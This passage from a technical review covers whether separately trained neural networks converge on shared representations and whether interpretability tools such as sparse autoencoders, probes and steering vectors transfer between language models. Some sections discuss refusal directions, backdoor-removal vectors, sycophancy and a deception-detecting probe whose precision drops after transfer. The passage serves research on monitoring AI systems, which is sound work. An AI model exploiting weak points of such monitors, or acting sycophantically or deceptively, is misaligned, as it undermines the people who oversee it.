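Li and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between the degree of overlap and the CKA score. It was 0.360 for overlapping examples, 0.566 for overlapping tasks and 0.747 when both increased together. Mutual information measures how well overlap predicts CKA, so a small but very regular rise in CKA could give a high value. The higher figure for tasks therefore doesn't show that tasks account for more of the similarity than data does.

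Networks that share no training examples can still have trained on the same statistics. In these experiments, the separate examples came from the same collections. Suppose we randomly divide ten million pairs of nearby words into two halves. If "rain" with "umbrella" makes up 1% of the pairs, each half contains about 50,000 of them, give or take about 160. The pair's PMI in one half would usually be within 0.01 of its PMI in the other. Separating the examples therefore rules out the possibility that two networks memorised the same documents, but it barely weakens the co-occurrence explanation.

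### Separate corpora in different languages

Training each network on a different language separates their training data much more thoroughly. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had each learned from text in only one language. Nine shared a design but had separate vocabularies and training texts, in English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. Five larger models, each with at least a billion parameters, came from different research groups. The researchers ran translations of the same sentences through the models and compared the final layers.

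| Models compared | Linear CKA, translations matched | Linear CKA, sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Nine small models, whole sentences | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Nine small models, single words and their translations | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Five larger models, whole sentences | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Translations also tend to share their length, names and numbers, and shuffling destroys those similarities too, so some of the gap between 0.78 and 0.17 may not come from meaning. Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation between each pair of small models on about 4,000 sentences. For new sentences, the rotated vector's closest match among about a thousand candidates was the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. Superficial similarities would hardly account for that result.

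They also tested whether a model could use the rotated vectors. They prompted the German model for the capital of one country, then replaced its internal states for the country's name with the English model's rotated states for another country. This raised the German model's probability for the other country's capital in 85% of trials. The German model's own states for the other country did so in 98% of trials, and random vectors did so in about half. Across five languages, the rotated states raised the probability in 66% to 85% of trials.

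A trial counted as a success even if the other capital didn't become the most likely answer. The researchers also chose, for each language separately, the layer at which to start replacing states, which may have improved the rates slightly. Still, they fitted the rotation to whole sentences, not to countries or capitals. The result is good evidence that these models share something usable.

Zhou and colleagues checked samples of the training data for foreign text and found at most 0.1% English in any of the eight other languages. In a collection of 1,000 megabytes, that is about one megabyte, less than the smallest training set on which they measured alignment. This makes identical documents an implausible explanation for most of the alignment. However, the check wouldn't detect a French article translated from English, so some of the collections may still share content.

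Shared statistical patterns in the training data remain a plausible explanation for the alignment. French and German writers both mention umbrellas when they write about rain, and a rotation could match the two patterns. Alignment was higher between English and German (0.82) than between Chinese and Arabic (0.64), and similarity in grammar predicted alignment better than the other factors tested. But speakers of languages with similar grammar often live near each other and write about similar things, so this comparison doesn't show that grammar alone explains the difference.

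Differences in training data can also reduce alignment. Parra's models had the same architecture but trained on different kinds of text, and they aligned less well than untrained networks. Networks with the same architecture therefore don't necessarily align after training.

### Shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues propose that models share a record of which objects have which attributes. On their account, each object has a few attributes from a long list, and its vector is approximately the sum of the directions for those attributes, plus noise. Models can use different directions and weights for the attributes, but each object has the same attributes in every model.

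For example, suppose dogs and cats have the attributes "animal", "pet" and "four-legged", while sharks have "animal" and "lives in the sea". If one model gives every attribute a weight of 1 and a direction at right angles to the others, the inner product is 3 for dog and cat and 1 for dog and shark. Another model might give "animal" a weight of 1, "pet" 0.5 and "four-legged" 2, which makes the inner products 5.25 and 1. Cats are closer to dogs than sharks are in both models, but by different amounts. This would explain why networks agree better on neighbours than on distances, a pattern the PMI derivation doesn't predict.

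To test the account, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from 30 sets of representations, then measured neighbour overlap using those features. Overlap was usually higher than with the original vectors, particularly between models of different modalities. However, they had discarded features active on more than 10% of inputs, which may raise alignment in much the same way as subtracting each model's average vector does. Higher overlap also doesn't establish that the features correspond to real attributes.

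This account overlaps with the co-occurrence account, because a model trained on text can learn that dogs have four legs only if the text reflects it somehow. The higher alignment of common words, reported earlier, also fits both accounts, since a model has more data for estimating either the co-occurrences or the attributes of frequent words.

### What follows and what merely goes together

Even if networks align because they record the same statistics, they may still share meanings. If Piantadosi and Hill are right that a model can learn conceptual roles from how people use words in text, the networks may have acquired the same meanings from those shared statistics.

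However, co-occurrence doesn't distinguish implication from association. Being a whale implies being a mammal, but the reverse isn't true. PMI has the same value in both directions, so it can't record this difference. "Doctor" and "hospital" might have the same PMI as "whale" and "mammal", although many doctors never work in a hospital. Combining PMI with the frequency of each word does give a direction. In the earlier example, 20% of the pairs with rain have an umbrella, and 25% of the pairs with an umbrella have rain. But these percentages only measure how often things occur together, and even 100% could reflect a habit of speech rather than an implication.

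In the study that transplanted states between language models, Cárdenas Piepereit also looked for signs of this difference. He used 12 pairs of associated concepts and 12 pairs of synonyms, none with similar spellings. At five layers in each of four models, he tested whether paired words lay closer together than chance would predict.

| Model | Associated concepts closer than chance | Synonyms closer than chance |
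|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | At all five layers | At all five layers |
| Qwen2-0.5B | At all five layers | At the last layer, not at the middle layers |
| FLAN-T5-base | At the first and last layers only | At the last layer, not at the middle layers |
| Phi-3-mini | Borderline at most layers | Not at the middle layers |

Cárdenas Piepereit describes three models as robustly clustering associates and one as robustly clustering synonyms. But in the layer-by-layer results, only Mistral and Qwen2 cluster associates consistently. He concludes that most of the similarities between these models reflect shared training statistics more than a deeper agreement about meaning.

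The result is a reason for caution, but it isn't conclusive. With only 12 pairs, the test could easily miss a real effect. The test also measures how each model arranges its own concepts, so it can't show whether associations make the models align with each other. And synonyms can have the same role without lying close together when a model processes them as single words, because their similarity may appear only when the model uses them in a sentence. A more direct test would check whether models still align on pairs that are strongly associated but support different conclusions, such as "hot" and "cold".

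Zhou and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question either. "France" and "Paris" often appear together in text, so a model could raise the probability of "Paris" by association alone. A more informative experiment would transplant a state and ask a question to which the strongest association is the wrong answer.

Defenders of the argument from use can reply that language models learn far more than which words occur together, because they predict each token from everything before it. "It's a whale, so it must be a …" usually has a different continuation from "It's a mammal, so it must be a …", and text also contains denials, corrections and questions with answers. The objection to PMI therefore doesn't apply to statistics in general.

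Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asks whether such richer statistics force systems to have similar internal organisation. A transducer is a system with hidden states that receives inputs and produces outputs. For example, one might alternate between outputting 0 and 1 while its input is "continue", and pause when the input is "stay". It needs only two states, but a system with four states could behave identically. We can then merge the four states in pairs to recover the simpler system.

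Cifuentes shows that for some simple patterns of behaviour, the systems that produce them can't be mapped onto each other even approximately. Linear transducers have vectors as states and linear maps as updates. If they are as small as possible and their behaviour is close enough to a given pattern, their states do all map approximately onto those of the same system, with an error at most proportional to the difference in behaviour. Cifuentes proves a similar result, under extra conditions, for systems in which the current state, the input and the output together determine the next state.

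A match of this kind covers how states lead to one another, so it is much closer to a shared conceptual role than a match in distances is. Learning the same statistics could therefore produce shared roles if the networks learn nearly all of them and store them compactly. Whether real language models meet these conditions is unknown. Experiments have found signs of the second kind of system in their residual streams, but Cifuentes knows of none that has found linear transducers there.

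### The world as a common cause

The co-occurrence explanation also doesn't explain why different collections have the same statistics. Rain makes people put up umbrellas, which affects both what they photograph and what they write. Huh and colleagues describe images and text as projections of one reality, which would make the world a common cause of both. If this is right, the explanations that networks align because of their data and because of the world can both be true, since the world affects the networks through the data.

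Alignment could also come from the habits of the people who produced the training data. Unicorns appear with rainbows in both pictures and stories because people put them there. Some patterns come from copying, and others from what people find worth recording. Weddings are much rarer than washing-up, but people photograph and describe them far more. Two networks could agree closely on such patterns and both be wrong about how common the events are. To attribute an alignment to the world, a researcher has to show that it persists when different people collect the data for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues' models come closer to meeting this standard than two English models do, but people wrote all their training text.

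### One false encyclopaedia and two true libraries

Suppose we train two networks from different random seeds on a single encyclopaedia, whose author deliberately misdescribes whales as fish that breathe water and lay eggs. The networks align almost perfectly. If we replace either network's state for "sparrow" with its state for "whale", it answers that the animal breathes water. The same happens if the "whale" state comes from the other network.

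If two networks trained on the same book both classify whales as fish, their agreement is no evidence that whales are fish, because the shared data fully explain it. Training a thousand more networks on that book would add no evidence. But the agreement is good evidence that "whale" has the same conceptual role in both networks, because they draw the same conclusions from it, just as two pupils who had learned from the same bad textbook would understand each other.

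Suppose we train one network on true reports by whalers and another on true reports by zoologists. No document appears in both collections, and neither group has read the other's work. If these networks align, copying can't be the reason. The most likely explanation is that both groups wrote about the same animals, although the groups also share human senses and some human interests. The alignment would be some evidence that the networks have learned facts about whales.

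Alignment is weaker evidence that the networks' representations share a conceptual role. The whalers' network may link "whale" to harpoons, oil and the price of a voyage, while the zoologists' network links it to lungs, milk and evolution. Both may place whales near dolphins and far from sparrows, and may even refer to the same animals, yet their inferences may overlap less than those of the two networks that learned from the prankster.

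An alignment score may reveal little about either question. We could correct only the encyclopaedia's false statements about whales and train a third network on the new edition. "Whale" would still occur near "ocean", "ship", "harpoon" and hundreds of other words, and only a few of its connections would change. The third network should therefore align very well with the first two, even though they would classify whales as fish and it would not. To detect this difference, we would have to examine what each network infers from "whale".

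## Transferring interpretability results from one model to another

Researchers usually study the internals of one model at a time and have to redo much of that work when a new model appears. If separately trained models have similar representations, researchers may be able to transfer results instead. The kind of match needed between the models depends on whether the result is a tool, a finding or a guarantee.

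An interpretability tool, such as a probe, sparse autoencoder or steering vector, is a vector or a set of weights that works inside a particular model. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Every model has its own coordinates, so moving a tool to another model requires a map between the two sets of coordinates. The map has to be accurate only in the directions that the tool reads or changes, and only on the kinds of input that people will use the tool on. Distances between representations don't have to match across the two models, because an affine map can stretch some directions and shrink others.

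An interpretability finding is a claim about how a model works, such as "this model has a direction for harmful requests and uses it to decide whether to refuse". The claim holds in a second model only if the corresponding direction responds to the same inputs and has the same effects on later layers. The two directions must therefore match in conceptual role, at least in part, and the toy networks F and G showed that perfectly matched geometry doesn't guarantee this.

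An error-rate guarantee, such as "this probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones", does not transfer from one model to another, however much their representations converge in general. The error rate depends on exactly which inputs score above a threshold, so it has to be measured in the new model.

### From a small model's autoencoder to a large one's

Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train, especially for large models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, reduced the cost by starting from an autoencoder for a smaller model in the same family. They fitted maps for three pairs: Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. The method has four steps:

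1. Choose a layer in the small model, and find the layer in the large model whose activations correlate best with it.
2. Run both models on the same general text and save the residual streams at those layers.
3. Train two affine maps together, one from the small model up to the large one and one back down. The training minimises the squared error of each map. It also penalises the maps if going up and then down, or down and then up, fails to return the original vector.
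4. Combine the maps with the small model's autoencoder.

The last step takes only matrix multiplication. Let h be a vector from the large model, and let the downward map turn it into hP + b. The small model's autoencoder then computes xE + e for its input x, and a simple function decides from the result which features are active. Putting the two together gives:

(hP + b)E + e = h(PE) + (bE + e)

So PE is the encoder matrix of a new autoencoder for the large model, and bE + e is its bias. Multiplying the old decoder matrix by the matrix of the upward map gives the new decoder directions.

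Without further training, this autoencoder works better than a random one but much worse than one trained on the large model. In the Gemma pair, it left as much as 42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that the smaller Gemma model has 2,304 dimensions and the larger one has 3,584, so all the transferred features lie in a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions. The autoencoder can't detect or reconstruct anything outside that subspace.

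The transferred weights are more useful as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, training from them reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from random weights. This figure includes the computation needed to fit the maps, but not the computation needed to train the small model's autoencoder or collect the activations. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps takes more computation than it saves.

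The saving in training shows that the small model's dictionary is a better starting point for the large model's autoencoder than random weights. It is weaker evidence that the two models have the same features, because what an autoencoder learns depends partly on its starting weights.

Chen and colleagues also stitched the models together and measured how well the combined models predicted text by their loss (lower is better). GPT-2 small stitched into GPT-2 medium had a loss of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07), while GPT-2 medium alone had 2.77. The map therefore lost very little of the small model's information. But the smaller Gemma model stitched into the larger one had a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). In that pair, the larger model's later layers could not fully use the map's output.

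### Structural, semantic and functional features

To find out which features transfer best, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active in every version and semantic otherwise. A feature for the last comma in a list would be structural.

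Chen and colleagues then estimated how much each feature contributed to predicting the next token, before and after the transfer from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, and correlated the two sets of estimates. Structural features transferred more consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models use many of their extra dimensions for more specific meanings, while the parts that handle the structure of language stay similar. The sorting into structural and semantic features is rough, though, because a structural feature counts as semantic if a single rewrite changes the structure slightly.

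Researchers identify functional features by their effect on the rest of the network. Chen and colleagues found two features in GPT-2 small that match earlier descriptions of "entropy" features, which adjust a model's confidence more than its choice of word. Both kept their characteristic properties in GPT-2 medium. Another feature in GPT-2 small switched off an attention head. To test it in GPT-2 medium, the researchers removed its contribution to individual heads. It still switched one head off, but it also switched another on, which they could not explain. Three features are too few to support a general claim, but unlike a correlation, this intervention tests what a feature does after transfer.

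### Native performance and the map's training texts

Probes transferred well between the two Pythia models. Chen and colleagues mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's activation space and applied a probe trained on the smaller model. Averaged over eight classification tasks, this probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model.

Steering was less reliable. In the Gemma pair, Chen and colleagues tried to make each model reply in a particular language, using the average difference between its activations on that language and on English as a steering vector. The transferred vectors worked on average, but results varied by language, from matching native vectors to having almost no effect. They worked better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

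Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and Qwen2 7B from Alibaba. They transferred steering vectors for 11 concepts, including happiness, fear and hallucination, between these models using maps fitted by least squares. The transferred vectors worked about as well as each model's own. For example, Llama 2's own hallucination vector raised the model's probability of choosing the hallucinated answer from 81.4% to 89.6%, and a vector from either of the other models raised it to 89.75%.

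These numbers are so close partly because of how the maps were fitted. In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same texts that defined the steering vector. Suppose the source model gives a positive and a negative example the vectors s₁ and s₂, and the target model gives them t₁ and t₂. Any linear map T that takes s₁ to t₁ and s₂ to t₂ must also satisfy:

(s₁ − s₂)T = t₁ − t₂

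If a linear map exactly fits all the examples used to compute a steering vector, it turns the source model's vector into the target model's own, even when the vector is an average over hundreds of examples. Least squares can usually find such a map when there are fewer examples than dimensions, and Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions. The result would be the same if the two models arranged the examples in completely unrelated ways. Successful steering with such a map therefore shows that the target has a working vector of its own, but not that the models share anything.

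Huang and colleagues' second experiment is more informative because they fitted the map on texts about a different concept. The table shows some of their results, with the emotion in the output rated from 0 to 10.

| Concept, source and target | No steering | Map fitted on the same concept | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, Llama 3.1 to Qwen2 | 3.82 | 7.66 | 7.42 |
| Happiness, Llama 2 to Qwen2 | 3.82 | 7.32 | 3.88 |
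| Fear, Qwen2 to Llama 2 | 5.74 | 8.84 | 5.62 |
| Fear, Llama 3.1 to Llama 2 | 5.74 | 7.96 | 5.58 |

Some vectors therefore still worked after being transferred through a map unrelated to them, while others lost all their effect. Huang and colleagues count 4 failures in 216 cases with the first kind of map and 17 in 216 with the second. But their published tables contain 108 comparisons for each kind, and steering moved the score in the wrong direction in 10 comparisons with the first kind and 22 with the second. In all 10 failures with the first kind, the target model's own vector also failed for the same concept and measure, as the equation predicts.

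*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer et al., 2025) also fitted its maps on the data that defined the vectors. It transferred vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) between models of up to 3 billion parameters. According to *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das et al., 2025), it mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder as the map and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. A nonlinear map fitted on the task's own data has even more freedom to reproduce the target model's native vector.

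Bello and colleagues fitted an affine map on ten million tokens of general text and used it to transfer vectors from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion-parameter one. The effects of transferred and native vectors were highly correlated across a range of multiple-choice tasks. Because the map was fitted on general text, this is better evidence that the match existed before anyone chose the task, although the two models have the same maker and tokenizer. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports successful transfers within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, using maps fitted only on the vectors the models use to score output tokens. For models from different makers, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports using a crosscoder's shared dictionary to transfer a vector for sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what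 they want to hear) from Llama to Qwen, where it had a similar effect.

### How much the map's training texts cover

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, varied the texts they used to fit the maps. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and tested three tools: a direction that makes models refuse requests, a direction that picks out correct answers, and a probe that distinguishes positive from negative film reviews. For the two directions, they report recovery, which is the transferred tool's improvement over no tool as a share of the native tool's improvement. For the probe, they report accuracy, which was 89.5% with the native probes.

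| Texts used to fit the map | Refusing harmless requests | Correct answers, ARC (science questions) | Correct answers, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus texts like those the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar texts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
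| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions, but carrying a random direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

A negative figure means the tool did worse than using no tool. The averages for refusal and correct answers leave out targets where the native tool did not work.

The map fitted on ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the native improvement on ARC, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The tool's input is a question followed by a possible answer, but the map's training texts contained only questions. A map can therefore transfer poorly when its training texts cover the right subject but differ in format from the tool's input.

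Armstrong and colleagues explain these results by coverage, the fraction of a tool's length that remains after mapping. They fitted their maps by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. If the training vectors' squared deviations from their average add up to s along some direction, the map keeps s / (s + λ) of a tool's component in that direction. For example, suppose λ = 1, and s is 99 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The map then turns the tool (3, 4), which has length 5, into (2.97, 2), so coverage is 0.72. Adding texts that raise the second s to 99 raises coverage to 0.99.

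Researchers can calculate coverage without labels from the target model, and Armstrong and colleagues found that it tracked recovery across more than 16,000 runs. But coverage only measures whether the map was fitted on data in the right directions. Their proof that good coverage ensures good transfer assumes that the two models correspond linearly on those data.

Sixteen harmful and 16 harmless prompts, without labels, were enough to raise the recovery of refusal steering to 102%. Transfer therefore needs little data, but this result is weaker evidence that the two models already correspond than the 54% recovered from ordinary questions. The equation for maps fitted on the tool's own kind of text applies here, at least roughly. Once the map reproduces where the target places harmful and harmless prompts, the source model's labels are enough to rebuild the target's own refusal direction.

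### Probes carry over better than steering vectors

The direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best changes it. Suppose two neurons each average 2 higher on positive texts than on negative ones, but the first has a variance of 1 within each group and the second a variance of 9. If their activations vary independently and are normally distributed within each group, adding them ranks a random positive text above a random negative one 81% of the time. Giving the first neuron nine times as much weight raises this to 93%. But a steering vector with the same weights would change the second neuron only a ninth as much as the first, even if later layers rely on the second.

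Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best direction for probing a concept is not always the best for steering it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, scaling the directions to disturb each model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% as much steering effect as the difference between the two classes' average activations. For sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well.

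They then transferred steering vectors and probes between the three models, using affine maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. Transferring a steering vector requires mapping it from the source model to the target. To transfer a probe, they used the reverse map to bring the target's activations into the source's activation space, then applied the source's probe to them.

Sadeghi and Becker measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Chance performance is 0.5. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' advantage over chance. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native effect, and in 11 of 12 comparisons they kept a smaller share than the probe did. This suggests that the models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed.

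Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The maps also fitted texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, so part of the loss in steering may come from the maps. AUROC can't rise above 1, which compresses differences between good probes.

### Effects on other words

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tested whether a transferred vector has the expected side effects. If a vector pushes a model towards the word "dog", it should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than "carburetor". This comes closer to testing conceptual role because it covers a whole pattern of consequences.

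In one study, researchers calculated a vector for each word, which is the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. For 56 pairings of models from different families, they fitted a rotation between the two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors for 300 other words from one model to the other. They then compared the effects of the transferred vectors and the receiving model's own vectors on 2,499 further words. The rank correlation between these effects was 0.78 for middle layers and 0.72 for late layers. It was zero or below when they fitted the rotation on shuffled pairs of words.

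An unrestricted linear map did slightly better, scoring 0.85 and 0.78. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), by contrast, rotations gave more consistent steering than linear regression, but scored 5.6 points below native vectors on a test of faithfulness to the concept. The two studies fitted their maps on different data, so the best kind of map may depend on the data used.

Murphy and Brostow also exchanged vectors between language models and image classifiers that had never trained on text. Once rotated, the vectors transferred in both directions between every pair of models, but they had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. About two-thirds of the increase was shared with closely related classes, so much of it was a push towards a general category rather than the particular object.

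### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so an interpretability tool built for the base model may work on it without a map between the two models' representations. Connor Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders usually transfer between base and chat models. A sensible first step is to apply the base model's tool unchanged, and to fit a map only if that fails.

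Armstrong and colleagues also tested transfers in both directions between four base models and their instruction-tuned versions. When the map's training data included texts like the tool's own, recovery was 93% to 101% for sentiment and TruthfulQA, and 61% to 92% for ARC. These tools all read information from the activations, so the results don't show that the models use it in the same way.

Fine-tuning can change how a model uses a direction in its activations. A base model may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones because different text tends to follow them, and fine-tuning may then teach it to refuse the harmful ones. The same probe could work perfectly in both models, but the finding that the model uses the probed direction to refuse would hold only for the fine-tuned one.

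### Checks on a transferred result

Four checks rule out the most common ways in which a transfer can appear to work:

1. **Held-out inputs.** Fit the map on texts unrelated to the tool, and test the tool on inputs that played no part in building either. Otherwise the map may simply reproduce the target's native tool.
2. **Shuffled pairs.** Fit the map again after shuffling which texts are paired. A random direction carried through the correct map is a useful second control. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Syed (2026) carried a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families and found that it changed the target's behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.
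3. **A native tool.** Train the same kind of tool on the target, and also measure what happens with no tool. Agarwal (2026) carried steering vectors between five models and reported that they succeeded 71.0% of the time. As *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out, native vectors succeeded 68.0% of the time, the baseline was 65.7%, and the advantage of the transferred vectors was not statistically significant.
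4. **An intervention in the target.** Add the direction, remove it, or replace it with the one for another concept, and check whether the right outputs change and the others stay the same.

The fourth check is unnecessary for a tool that only has to detect something, but a finding requires it because a finding is a claim about what the model does with the information.

### Why an error rate has to be measured again

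Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers in one model and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. After transfer to a second model, it catches 90% and raises a false alarm on 5%. In both models, 1% of answers are deceptive, or 100 in every 10,000.

| | Original model | After transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers caught | 95 | 90 |
| Honest answers flagged | 99 | 495 |
| Share of flagged answers that are deceptive | 49% | 15% |

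The last row is the probe's precision, the share of alarms that are real. It falls from about half in the original model to less than one in six after transfer. Recall falls by only 5 points. Most of the drop in precision comes from the rise in false alarms, because honest answers are 99 times as common as deceptive ones.

This would barely change the usual summary scores. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC falls from about 0.998 to 0.981, so the transferred probe keeps 97% of the original's advantage over chance. That is a larger share than any of the transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept in Sadeghi and Becker's study.

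Raising the threshold could bring the false alarm rate back to 1%. On the same assumption, precision would recover to about 42%, but the probe would catch only 73% of deceptive answers. Choosing that threshold requires many honest answers from the second model, because even among 1,000, a true rate of 1% gives only about ten false alarms, give or take three. Measuring recall requires known examples of deception in the second model, which may be much harder to collect.

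### Shared readability and shared use

A probe that passes the first three checks shows that both models contain the same information in corresponding directions. This shared readability can exist even when one model doesn't use the information, as with "mammal" in networks F and G. Reusing an autoencoder's weights to save computation doesn't show shared use either.

Steering can show more if the map came from unrelated texts. The vectors from Sadeghi and Becker, those from Bello and colleagues, and some of those from Huang and colleagues meet this condition. They show that the target's later layers respond to the direction as expected. The side effects that Murphy and Brostow report are stronger evidence, because a vector that only made the target more likely to produce one word would not reproduce the changes in thousands of others. But these side effects cover only effects on outputs,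 not which inputs produce the state or what the model infers from it over several steps.

A model may respond to a push along a direction that it doesn't normally use, but removing the direction tests whether the model relies on it. Armstrong and colleagues used maps fitted only on ordinary questions to transfer a refusal direction to the target models, then removed it. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 71% as much as when they removed the native direction. Removing random directions had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that, for this one behaviour, models from different makers share part of a mechanism as well as the information it uses.
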